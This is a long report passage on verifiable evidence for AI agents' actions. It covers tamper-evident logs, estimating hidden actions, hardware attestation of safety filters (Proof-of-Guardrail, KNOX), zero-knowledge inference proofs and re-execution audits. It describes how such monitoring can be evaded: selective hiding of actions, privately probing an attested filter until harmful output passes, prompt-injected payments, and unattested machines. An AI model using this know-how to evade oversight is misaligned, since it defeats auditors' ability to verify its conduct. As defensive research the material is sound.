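The design also suits an owner who has hired someone else to run the agent. The payment company runs its own assistant, so only it could decrypt the receipts, and an injured customer would depend on it to produce them. For Rule A, the bank's ordinary records are more useful because an auditor can get them from the bank.

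### Numbered receipts and the count of missing entries

Customers, unlike banks, see the advice about cleaning products, so receipts they hold could serve as an independent record for Rule B. Beshane's prototype already issues signed receipts that give each record's place in the log. If the chat service did the same and included a hash of each answer, a customer with receipt 5,208 could demand entry 5,208. A log that skipped from 5,207 to 5,209 would have a visible gap, and a different answer under 5,208 would not match the hash the company had signed.

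Numbering the entries cannot reveal an answer that went out without a number, because it leaves no gap. Entries lost from the end of the log also leave no gap, unless a customer produces a later receipt. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses from real agents' logs. When records disappeared one at a time, a method based on gaps in the numbering gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in 94% of trials. That share fell to 0.2% when 5% of actions bypassed the numbering, and to zero when records disappeared in runs of twelve.

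Where no reliable numbering exists, several incomplete records can together give an estimate of what all of them missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the assistant also edits supplier details. Its activity logs miss some edits because of outages, and the final state of the database misses edits that later ones overwrote. Say 120 edits appear in both sources, 80 only in the logs and 30 only in the database. If the two sources miss edits independently, the number that appear in neither is about

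80 × 30 / 120 = 20

Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that carried the logs. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running them had slept or was low on battery; counting those as failures gives 269 of 300. Without the database-style record of the final state, the method had only the two activity logs, which lost entries in the same outages, and the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

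This method can fail without warning. When Theodoro simulated losses a fifth higher for actions that the final state couldn't show, the intervals' coverage fell to 19%, though they stayed almost as narrow as before. An operator or AI system that hides particular actions causes selective losses like these, so the method is much better suited to accidental losses than to concealment. An estimate of 20 missing edits can undermine a claim that the log is complete, but it doesn't identify those edits or show that anyone broke a rule.

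### Facts signed by outside institutions

An entry can also be present, unaltered and wrong. The payment check might have logged "supplier verified" for Norden Supplies because the assistant said so. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that agents collect evidence from outside authorities before any high-risk action. The agent declares what it intends to do and receives a random identifier for that action. It then asks each authority for a signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. A control service verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule that refuses the action by default.

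Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are prescribing medicines and releasing software. For a large payment, the company register could confirm that the supplier exists, and the supplier's bank could confirm who owns the account. The agent can't forge these statements or reuse one from an earlier payment. But an authority can sign a false statement, and the facts may change before the money leaves. The scheme also covers only actions that somebody has designated as high-risk. An agent could pursue a harmful plan through steps that each have valid evidence.

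### When a record can support a legal finding

Even a complete and truthful log may not contain the fact in dispute. Janssen proposes a criterion for yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company. The record must sort events into the categories the law uses, for example by marking a file as personal data. It must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority at that moment or which message drew on which file.

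Janssen asks whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. The entry "11:02, Norden Supplies, 14,000 euros, approved" records neither. It would be the same whether the manager had ten minutes and a working "refuse" button or the payment had already gone out when the request appeared on screen.

Put this way, the criterion is hard to dispute, partly because it is close to a definition. A record can't settle a question if it omits the facts that decide the answer. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if ordinary records already had both features, and has planned an experiment to test whether they do. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One would see plain action logs, the second would also see how the events were related, and the third would see the legal categories as well.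 If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report has no results from the experiment.

The criterion is too strong if "record" means a single file. An engineer could testify that the payment server waits for a click before it contacts the bank, and a staff register could show that the manager had signing power on 3 June. With that evidence, the bare entry might satisfy a judge. Janssen partly allows for this by accepting the two features in any "functionally equivalent form", so the criterion works best as a test of the evidence as a whole. Evidence that fails the criterion cannot settle a question, but it can still make one answer more likely. Janssen also stresses that a company can label events falsely in a record that meets the criterion.

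*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses a similar idea to test methods that judge whether evidence is sufficient. It separately labels each property that a question requires. A method overclaims if it outputs "sufficient" because a record exists, even though the record lacks a required property. For example, software would overclaim if it found the word "approved" in a log and reported that human oversight had worked.

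### What an "approved" click proves

Rule A demands "recorded human approval", so on the narrowest reading any click by a person satisfies it. A finding that a person could really have stopped the payment requires several other records:

| Question | Evidence beyond the click | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the click cover this payment? | An approval signed over the payee, account and amount | The screen may have displayed different details |
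| Did the finance manager click? | The sign-in record from a separate identity service | Someone else may have used the manager's unlocked computer |
| Did the manager have authority? | The register of signing powers as it stood at 11:02 | The register may have been out of date |
| Could the manager have stopped it? | The times when the request appeared, the click arrived and the money left, plus a test showing that "refuse" blocks a payment | Forty other requests may have been waiting |
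| Did the manager have enough information? | A saved copy of the screen and the invoice | The manager may not have read them |

Published designs cover some of this. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires signed receipts that include the action's parameters and, if a person approved the action, the approver's identity, the decision and its time. Its list of required fields doesn't include when the request reached the approver or what the approver saw. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* would add the full delegation chain, so that an auditor can trace authority back to the person who first granted it.

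An action's parameters, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, are the most important details to record. Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft internet standard for agent identity includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields but not details such as the recipient. If the approval log contains only "payment approved", the record is the same whether a manager approved 1,400 euros or 14,000. The company can then cite that approval for whichever payment needs one.

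Asking a person to approve every action may weaken the evidence, because people who get constant requests tend to trust the machine and approve them without checking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one approval can cover a defined batch. For Rule A, the manager could review a list of ten suppliers and amounts once, and an auditor could still match each payment to the list.

Patterns across many approvals help show whether the manager really reviewed the requests. If the manager approved all 600 requests in May, most of them within two seconds, a claim of careful checking is hard to believe. The company could also send an occasional fake invoice and record whether the manager refuses it. Both kinds of evidence describe the manager's habits, and the Norden request may have been an exception. The manager can testify about that request directly. But if the manager remembers comparing the invoice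 with the supplier register, a click 1.8 seconds after the request appeared would count heavily against that account.

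## Hardware attestation: proving which safety code ran

All the records described so far come from software that somebody could have modified, as Dai and colleagues modified aider. An auditor who knew exactly which program wrote an entry could rule out that kind of fraud.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a way to check which safety code ran. It is a part of a processor or server that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can issue an attestation of which program is running. Checking this attestation from another machine is called remote attestation. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who controls the operating system sees only scrambled data.

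### From published code to signed report

Suppose the company puts Rule B's classifier inside a program, f, that screens every question and every draft answer. Jin and colleagues set out how to prove that f handled a particular answer:

1. The company publishes f's source code, so that anyone can build the program and compute its hash.
2. The TEE loads f and hashes it before it starts. This hash, m, is the measurement.
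3. The company gives f its private material, such as the assistant's instructions. The measurement doesn't cover this material, so the company can keep it secret.
4. A customer sends a question, x. The program produces a screened answer, r, and computes d = H(x, r).
5. The program passes d to the hardware, which signs a document containing m and d with a key that the company can't read.
6. The customer or an auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker or cloud provider that vouches for it. They then compare m with the hash of the published code and recompute d from the question and answer.

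The hardware would sign any value of d, and it doesn't examine the question or the answer. The value is meaningful only because m identifies f, whose published code computes d from the real question and answer. If the company substitutes a program that skips the classifier, it can still get a valid signature, but the document will contain a different m.

Each step depends on somebody other than the verifier:

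| Step | Who must be trusted | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Building f | Whoever compiled it, unless outsiders can rebuild it and get the same hash | The running program comes from the published code |
| Loading f | The chip maker or cloud provider | The TEE hashes the program correctly and keeps the owner out |
| Adding private material | The programmers who wrote f | Nothing added later can switch off the classifier or get round it |
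| Screening the answer | People who have reviewed f, and any outside service it calls | The code does what the company says it does |
| Signing | Whoever holds the chip maker's or cloud provider's master keys | They never certify a false signing key |
| Verifying | Whoever keeps the list of expected hashes | The list is current and leaves out versions with known flaws |

The first row is harder to satisfy than it looks because most software doesn't build identically twice, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The usual substitute is a trusted build service that signs a statement linking the source code to the finished program. The post also recommends that the verifier send a random number for each report to include, so that the company can't present an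 old report as a new one.

Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so AWS both measured the program and vouched for the signing key. They argue that a developer who already rents servers from AWS needs no additional auditor. AWS is a better witness than the company in the case of the customer who mixed the cleaning products, because it has little reason to lie about one chatbot's filter. It would be a poor witness in a dispute about an assistant that it operated.

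### Proof-of-Guardrail: design and cost

Jin and colleagues tested their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use software tools and answer messages, running as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a relay program inside the enclave, the isolated region that the TEE protects. The relay applied the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. Telegram users could ask for an attestation in the chat. The relay attached the signed document itself, so the language model could not make one up.

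The developer's agent enters the enclave after the measurement, which keeps its instructions private. But if the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text, such as instructions to the model, after the measurement.

The prototype's attestations are weaker evidence than the general design would provide because its content filter, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the enclave. The attested code sent each text to the filter through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to companies hosting models. An attestation therefore shows that the program requested a verdict and acted on the reply, but the verifier has to trust OpenRouter and the host for the verdict. The program can at least confirm that it has connected to the genuine OpenRouter service.

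The Telegram version also signed only the answer, not the question. The company could therefore present "Yes, you can safely mix those", a reply about flour and sugar, as the answer to a different question, and the signature would still verify. The general design prevents this by including the question, x, in the hash.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time because the altered code gave the wrong measurement, the altered attestation had an invalid signature, and the altered answer didn't match d. These trials confirm that the software performs these checks correctly, but the researchers didn't test the enclave's hardware or try to get harmful text past the guardrail.

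Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, because of extra encryption and network relays. With the content filter, replies averaged about 3.4 seconds inside the enclave and 2.5 outside it. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 server it was compared with, because a Nitro enclave must hold the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. The difference is about $132 a month for a server that runs continuously. The ratio overstates the added cost for a company that already rents larger machines, since the cheaper server is very small.

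### What a pass from a proven filter is worth

Jin and colleagues also measured how often their guardrails were right. They tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of labelled chat messages, and tested Loki, a program that looks up factual claims on the web, on question-and-answer data. Precision is the share of items given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving a label that get it:

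| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Not factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The 46% miss rate given earlier comes from the recall of 0.54. The precision of the "safe" label is closer to what a customer wants to know, which is how many of the items that passed were unsafe. In this test, 13% of the items that passed were unsafe.

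That 13% depends on the test data, in which the figures imply that roughly 23% of items were unsafe. A measure that carries over better to other traffic compares how often the filter passes unsafe and safe items:

0.46 / 0.89 ≈ 0.52

A proven pass thus roughly halves the odds that an item is unsafe. If 1% of the assistant's drafts are dangerous, about 0.5% of those that pass will be dangerous. A better filter would reduce the odds much further, but its attestation would differ only in the measurement. Anyone relying on an attestation also needs the filter's error rates, measured on similar material.

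The attestation for the answer about cleaning products is nearly conclusive evidence that the company kept its promise if Rule B is read narrowly. Under the broad reading, it proves that the classifier processed the advice and let it through. It could even help the customer by showing that the company relied on a filter it knew to be weak.

The 0.52 also applies only when nobody is trying to beat the filter. A verifier needs the guardrail's source code to know which measurement to expect, so the developer has the code too and can test answers privately until a harmful one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers this way while presenting valid proofs. They warn against advertising an attestation as proof of safety, and they want verifiers to insist on guardrails that researchers have already tested hard.

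Attestation is much stronger evidence for Rule A. An outsider can read the payment check's few lines of code and confirm that they apply the rule. If attestation proves that this code ran on a 14,000-euro request with a particular approval as input, it comes close to proving that the code decided correctly. The only remaining doubt is about the inputs, such as whether the manager gave the approval.

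### KNOX: attesting every step of an agent's run

An attestation for one reply provides little evidence about an agent that takes forty actions before replying. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) extend attestation to the agent's whole run in *KNOX*. They designed the system for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under supervision before release, and built it on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models.

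Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls and their parameters. The list goes into a manifest with the applicable privacy laws, the operating-system functions the tools need, and the stopping conditions. The TEE attests that this manifest came from this request. A reference monitor, also inside the TEE, then compares each action with the manifest before allowing it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Baltic Paper 2,300 euros, but an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay Norden Supplies 14,000. The second payment doesn't match the expected call, so the monitor blocks it and records the attempt.

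The monitor records actions and verdicts in a hash chain like the payment log's, except that each hash also covers the step's number. When the run finishes, the hardware signs the last hash together with a second hash that covers how the steps branched among several agents. Anyone can compute a consistent chain for an invented run, but only the attested monitor can get the hardware to sign one under the right measurement. A chain with no hardware signature counts as the record of an unfinished run, such as one that crashed.

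Each record covers a single run, so a company that made fifty runs could hand over records of only the best forty. A regulator would need another way to count the runs.

KNOX's exact checks and its one judged check performed differently, as expected from Rule A and Rule B. The exact checks, which cover tool calls and stopping conditions, were correct every time. The judged check uses a language model to decide whether each disclosure of personal data complies with European data protection law and the American health privacy law HIPAA. With agents built on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-14B, it blocked every forbidden disclosure and allowed 96% and 90% of the permitted ones, respectively. With Gemma-3-12B, it blocked 81.8% of forbidden disclosures and allowed 92.5% of permitted ones. The judge was the same model throughout. Duddu and colleagues scored only the disclosures each agent attempted,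 from a pool of 75 forbidden and 75 permitted cases. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests involved no real mailboxes or bank accounts.

The exact checks depend on a plan that the planner can complete in advance. If the request is to "pay every invoice in the inbox", the amounts aren't known until the agent opens the invoices, so KNOX would either block legitimate payments or need a looser plan. Duddu and colleagues accept some needless blocking in a test setting, where the blocking rate is itself useful information for the regulator, but it would be less tolerable in a payments department.

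KNOX's proof also only partly covers the operating system restrictions it relies on. A tool can ask the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the monitor can't see requests made from inside the tool's own code. In a test of 100 attempted violations involving such requests, some visible to the monitor and some hidden inside tools, the monitor alone stopped 74%. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised that to 100%. The attestation includes the list of restrictions, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't by itself show that the system installed them, and they leave that to future work. Later in the paper, they write that verifiers can confirm the operating system enforced a ban on network access, which is a stronger claim than this limitation allows.

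KNOX's record-keeping and checks took between 18 and 53 milliseconds per run, well under 1% of the time the models took. The hardware signature takes about 4 of those milliseconds, regardless of the run's length. This overhead isn't comparable to Jin and colleagues' 25% to 38%, because KNOX's baseline was already running inside a TEE. Duddu and colleagues cite other benchmarks that put the overhead of the TEE itself below 7%.

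*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes a similar approach on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from the authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents running on the same cluster.

### Attestation in commercial services

AI companies have so far used TEEs mainly to support promises about privacy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, whose encrypted version runs models inside TEEs. Cohere promises that it can't read customers' data in this version, and the evidence for that promise takes the same form as evidence that a filter ran. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself, along with the cloud provider, among the parties a customer need not trust. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company plans to publish all the software that serves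 its models so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

Hardware attestation still requires some trust. Cohere acknowledges that the chip maker's and cloud platform's low-level software is partly closed. An attestation can show that those components are genuine and which version is running, but outsiders can't inspect them. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel Trust Authority, a service independent of Cohere, checks the hardware's evidence. On servers with Intel processors, however, Intel both made the chip and owns the service that checks its evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, more strongly, calling its assurances difficult to verify.

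Two incidents in November 2026 tested such evidence in practice. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a breach at Phala, a company that offers only TEE-based AI services. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and Miller comments that "a TEE only helps if it's used". At another provider, NEAR AI, an intruder exploited a flaw in the software inside the TEE. The hardware worked as intended, and the attestation correctly identified the program, which was vulnerable.

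NEAR AI's code was open, and a company that makes an app for the service had reviewed every version since July. The company reported part of the weakness in August but missed the steps the intruder used. Miller also describes a flaw in a third provider's encryption that four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed. The software underlying these services had received only one professional audit, in 2025. An attestation that matches published code is much weaker evidence when no professional auditor has examined that code.

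Settings that the measurement doesn't cover are another weak point. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits found in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI features that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. Suppose the company's classifier reads a setting after it starts, which can be either "block" or "watch only". The measurement is the same for both, so a valid attestation could accompany a filter that blocks nothing. To prevent this, the company can put the setting inside the measured program, or have the program include it in the data that the hardware signs. An auditor should ask for a list of everything that can change the program's behaviour and check that the measurement or the signed data cover each item.

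### Trusting the chip makers

Every attestation ultimately depends on a few companies. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, and they or the cloud providers hold the keys that certify hardware as genuine. Gloria Z treats these keys as the hardest problem. Anyone who controls a maker's certifying key can produce a valid report for any program without owning the chip. Outsiders can't inspect how the makers generate and guard the keys, or confirm that a finished chip matches its design.

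Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to stop software attacks, and people with physical access to a server have undermined some of them. Duddu and colleagues say that KNOX's guarantees will cover physical attacks only after chip makers add defences against them. A company that hosts its own TEE has a motive to falsify its records and unlimited physical access to the machine, so the same attestation is better evidence if it comes from a server in an independent provider's data centre.

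One reason to rely on the hardware anyway is that it is already in ordinary servers and runs large models with tolerable overhead, whereas proofs that need no trusted chip are still far slower. Gloria Z adds that business demand for private AI services gives companies a commercial reason to fix flaws and open their systems to inspection. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security chips, some of which have reached commercial products. The post concludes that the known problems are numerous but mostly fixable, and that open hardware is the way to fix them.

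Some critics think the chips are easier to audit than the operating system running on them. A maker can't cheaply change a chip after it leaves the factory, so designers have a strong reason to keep it simple, while the operating system is far more complicated and changes every week. These critics also think open designs aren't essential, because a law could require makers to show their designs to outside experts in confidence. Others reject the technology altogether because companies have long used it to stop people from controlling devices they own, and because a system that lets an authority confirm which software a machine runs could serve censorship or surveillance as easily as safety.

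The November incidents support the view that software is the more urgent worry, since in both the hardware was either bypassed by a setting or worked correctly. How much the remaining doubt about hardware matters depends on the dispute. To forge an attestation for the cleaning-products answer, the company would need help from a chip maker or cloud provider, or a sophisticated attack on the server. Few companies would attempt that to defend one lawsuit, so a court could reasonably give the attestation considerable weight as evidence of which program ran. Gloria Z is mainly concerned with treaties between states, where the same attestation could be worthless because a government might put pressure on a chip maker in its own country.

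### Monitoring by outside auditors

With a TEE, an auditor can check, without reading any conversations, whether Rule B's classifier runs on all of them. Many customers would object to an auditor reading their conversations. Gloria Z proposes that the measured program itself apply the required filters, keep an audit log and pass flagged conversations to a second protected system that decides what to do about them. The auditor reviews the code and requests attestations from every machine.

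OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a related system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Automated software looks for misuse across related conversations, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, without the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

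A company that keeps no conversations can't later produce the answer about cleaning products, or run a better classifier over June's traffic to see what the old one missed. It would have attestations and alert counts, but only the customer would have a copy of the answer. If the attestation included a hash of the question and answer, a court could still confirm that the customer's copy was genuine.

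OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention hardware attestation. In November the company began testing a separate feature, Private Inference, in what it calls "attested confidential environments", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Updates matter particularly for evidence because every new version of the filter has a new measurement. An auditor judging an attestation from 3 June needs to know which measurements were acceptable that day. Miller describes providers that keep their attestations and code changes in public logs for this purpose. The witnesses and time-stamps that protect a payment log can also protect these logs.

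Valid attestations, however many there are, can't rule out the existence of an unattested machine. Gloria Z points out that the software managing a server could start a second isolated program with no monitoring, and that neither program could detect the other. In a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, 1% of the capacity could do a great deal of unreported work. Measurements of electricity use and network traffic might reveal this work, though there is no settled method. People on site can also look for what the attestations leave out. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on site.

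For payments, a neater solution combines attestation with the single gate that Rhodes and Kang proposed. The payment check creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the hardware attests to the matching public key. The bank registers that public key and refuses any transfer without a matching signature. Even if a second, unmonitored assistant existed, it could not pay anyone from that account. The auditor would need the attestation, a review of the code, and the bank's confirmation that it accepts no other key.

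Rule B has no bank to act as the gate, but the customer's own software can partly fill that role. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes an app that verifies the server's attestation when connecting to it. A chat app could similarly display only answers that have a valid attestation from the approved filter. The company usually writes the app too, so an auditor would also have to check the app. Customers who used the service through another program would not have this protection.

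## Checking the computation itself: zero-knowledge proofs and re-execution

An attestation depends on trusting a chip maker. Cryptographic proofs and re-execution avoid this dependence by checking the computation itself. A proof lets an outsider confirm that a stated model or rule turns a given input into a given output, without repeating the computation. Re-execution means repeating the computation on a machine the outsider trusts and comparing the results.

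### Turning Rule A into equations

Suppose the company wants to show an auditor that every unapproved payment in June's log was within the limit, but won't disclose the amounts. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The procedure is much the same for a payment rule and a language model:

1. The company commits to the secret data by publishing a fingerprint, here the root of its Merkle-tree log. For a language model, it would publish a fingerprint of the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.
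2. Programmers translate the computation into equations between whole numbers.
3. The company's software runs the computation, commits to the intermediate values and encodes them as polynomials. It then evaluates the polynomials at random points that it couldn't predict when it made the commitment.
4. The auditor's software checks that the results satisfy the equations and match the commitments.

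A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n points. The points are chosen from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false value has almost no chance of going undetected. Random masks stop the results from revealing anything about the payments.

For an unapproved payment of x euros, Rule A requires that 10,000 − x isn't negative. Programmers can express this by writing the difference with 14 binary digits, b₀ to b₁₃:

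b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 8,192b₁₃ = 10,000 − x

bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every digit

The second line forces each digit to be 0 or 1. For a payment of 9,400 euros the difference is 600, or 512 + 64 + 16 + 8, so the equations have a solution. For the 14,000 euros paid to Norden Supplies it is −4,000, and they have none. (These systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, as a clock does at twelve. With a prime of about two billion, −4,000 becomes a number just under two billion, but 14 digits can't express anything above 16,383.)

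That makes 15 equations per payment. Checking the manager's signature on an approval and tying each amount to the log's root would add many thousands more, but an ordinary computer could still handle them easily.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway through which one agent can prove to another that its private data satisfy a policy. The main weakness of such proofs, which the paper calls the "source-integrity gap", is that they cover only the data the company supplied. If the log shows 9,400 euros where the bank shows 14,000, or leaves out a payment, the company can still prove that the log complies.

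### Proving a language model's answer

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the computation behind answers from models with about 32 billion weights. Processing 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) with such a model takes roughly 500 trillion multiplications. The system checks whole tables of multiplications at random points, so it doesn't have to commit to each one. It still commits to about 600 billion values and makes 700 billion table lookups, for steps such as rounding.

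The computation must also have a single correct result. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Solberg replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding has one permitted outcome. This changes the model slightly. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, the integer and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

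A company that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer version to its customers. If it served the original and tried to prove the answers with the integer version, fewer than one in a thousand 50-token answers would match, assuming that positions differ independently. Song (2026) tries to remove this restriction in *FlashProve-Next* by setting rounding limits for each operation, so that a proof can cover ordinary floating-point serving. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

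Proofs of this kind are recent. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to show that models with private weights had reached stated test scores. A system from the same year, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. FlashProve and Sable each run on a single GPU:

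| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token text | 59 s alone, about 9 s each in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 21 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A whole reply, in a text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

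The 59-second figure comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method. The 9-second figure is based on FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That speed counts every token the model reads. Solberg points out that a default proof checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but more loosely. FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes between likely tokens, and a reply that the company cut short passes as a shorter reply. If the company had removed a warning from the end of the cleaning-products answer, the proof would not reveal the removal.

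Sable covers the random choices and the stopping point. The random choices follow from a seed that depends on a number the customer supplies, so the company can't rerun the model until it gets a convenient answer. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times, measured against a different baseline. At Sable's price, proving a million requests of that length would cost $64,000. Proving one disputed answer costs a few cents, and a company could do it months later if it had served the integer version and kept the prompt, seed and reply.

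No company yet appears to sell such proofs for large models. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found no such product at the four vendors it examined and rated the technique "Requires R&D". FlashProve came later but is a prototype. Pogorelec reports that its developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but don't guarantee that the running code matches the protocol. A court would therefore still need an expert to vouch for the program that checks FlashProve's proofs.

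### From the right model, but still wrong

Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor re-execution tests whether an output was acceptable. If the company used either method to prove that its model wrote the cleaning-products answer, it would have proved that its model gave dangerous advice.

For Rule B, the company would do better to prove what its classifier did. A classifier can be much smaller than the assistant, so the proof requires less computation. It could show that a particular classifier scored this answer below the blocking threshold, without the customer having to trust a chip maker. Like an attestation, the proof would support only the narrow reading of Rule B.

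Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that the commitment used in a proof binds the company to particular weights, not to "a marketing name". Someone independent therefore has to record that those weights belong to the model that went through safety testing.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

To rerun an answer, an auditor needs the model, the full prompt, the settings, the software versions and the random seed. The company may have to let the auditor work on its premises, because few companies will hand over their model's weights.

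Rule A gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same payment, but a language model may not, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

GPUs split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The software chooses the split to suit the chip and the number of requests it is processing together, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with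 235 billion weights and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

Several groups have tried to make results exactly repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving system designed to give bit-identical results whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server run normally, then recomputes the tokens in a fixed order and rolls back if they differ. Cankaya (2026) found that ordinary software already repeats its results exactly when the right conditions are fixed, and used software emulation to predict the outputs of four types of NVIDIA GPU. When results are exactly repeatable, the auditor only has to compare two hashes. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by rerunning the computation, so it depends on exact repeatability; a single differing bit would make an honest operator look dishonest.

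### How much difference to tolerate

Many services run on a mixture of chips and software and can't repeat an answer exactly. An auditor then has to decide how much difference is innocent. Karvonen and colleagues have the company and the auditor use the same random seed. At each position, the auditor's copy of the model gives every possible token a score, which combines the model's preference with random noise generated from the seed. The highest score wins. The auditor then computes a gap:

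gap = score of the auditor's winning token − score of the token the company sent

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, as over 98% were in their tests. It is small when the two tokens were nearly tied, and large when the company sent a token that the model was very unlikely to choose. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the company if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model on all acceptable chips and software and measures how large the average gets when nobody is cheating.

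With at most 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated genuine runs from runs of a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, 8-bit compression of the model's working memory. For one model, allowing for different GPUs widened the tolerance so much that the standard test could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness.

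Choosing the tolerance involves judgement. With that same model, one widely used software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit compression did, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the acceptable range. A company accused of swapping its model could argue in court that the auditor drew the range too narrowly. The test is also weaker with fewer tokens. The cleaning-products answer might be only 100 tokens long, so the test is better evidence of how the company ran its service in June than of which model wrote that answer.

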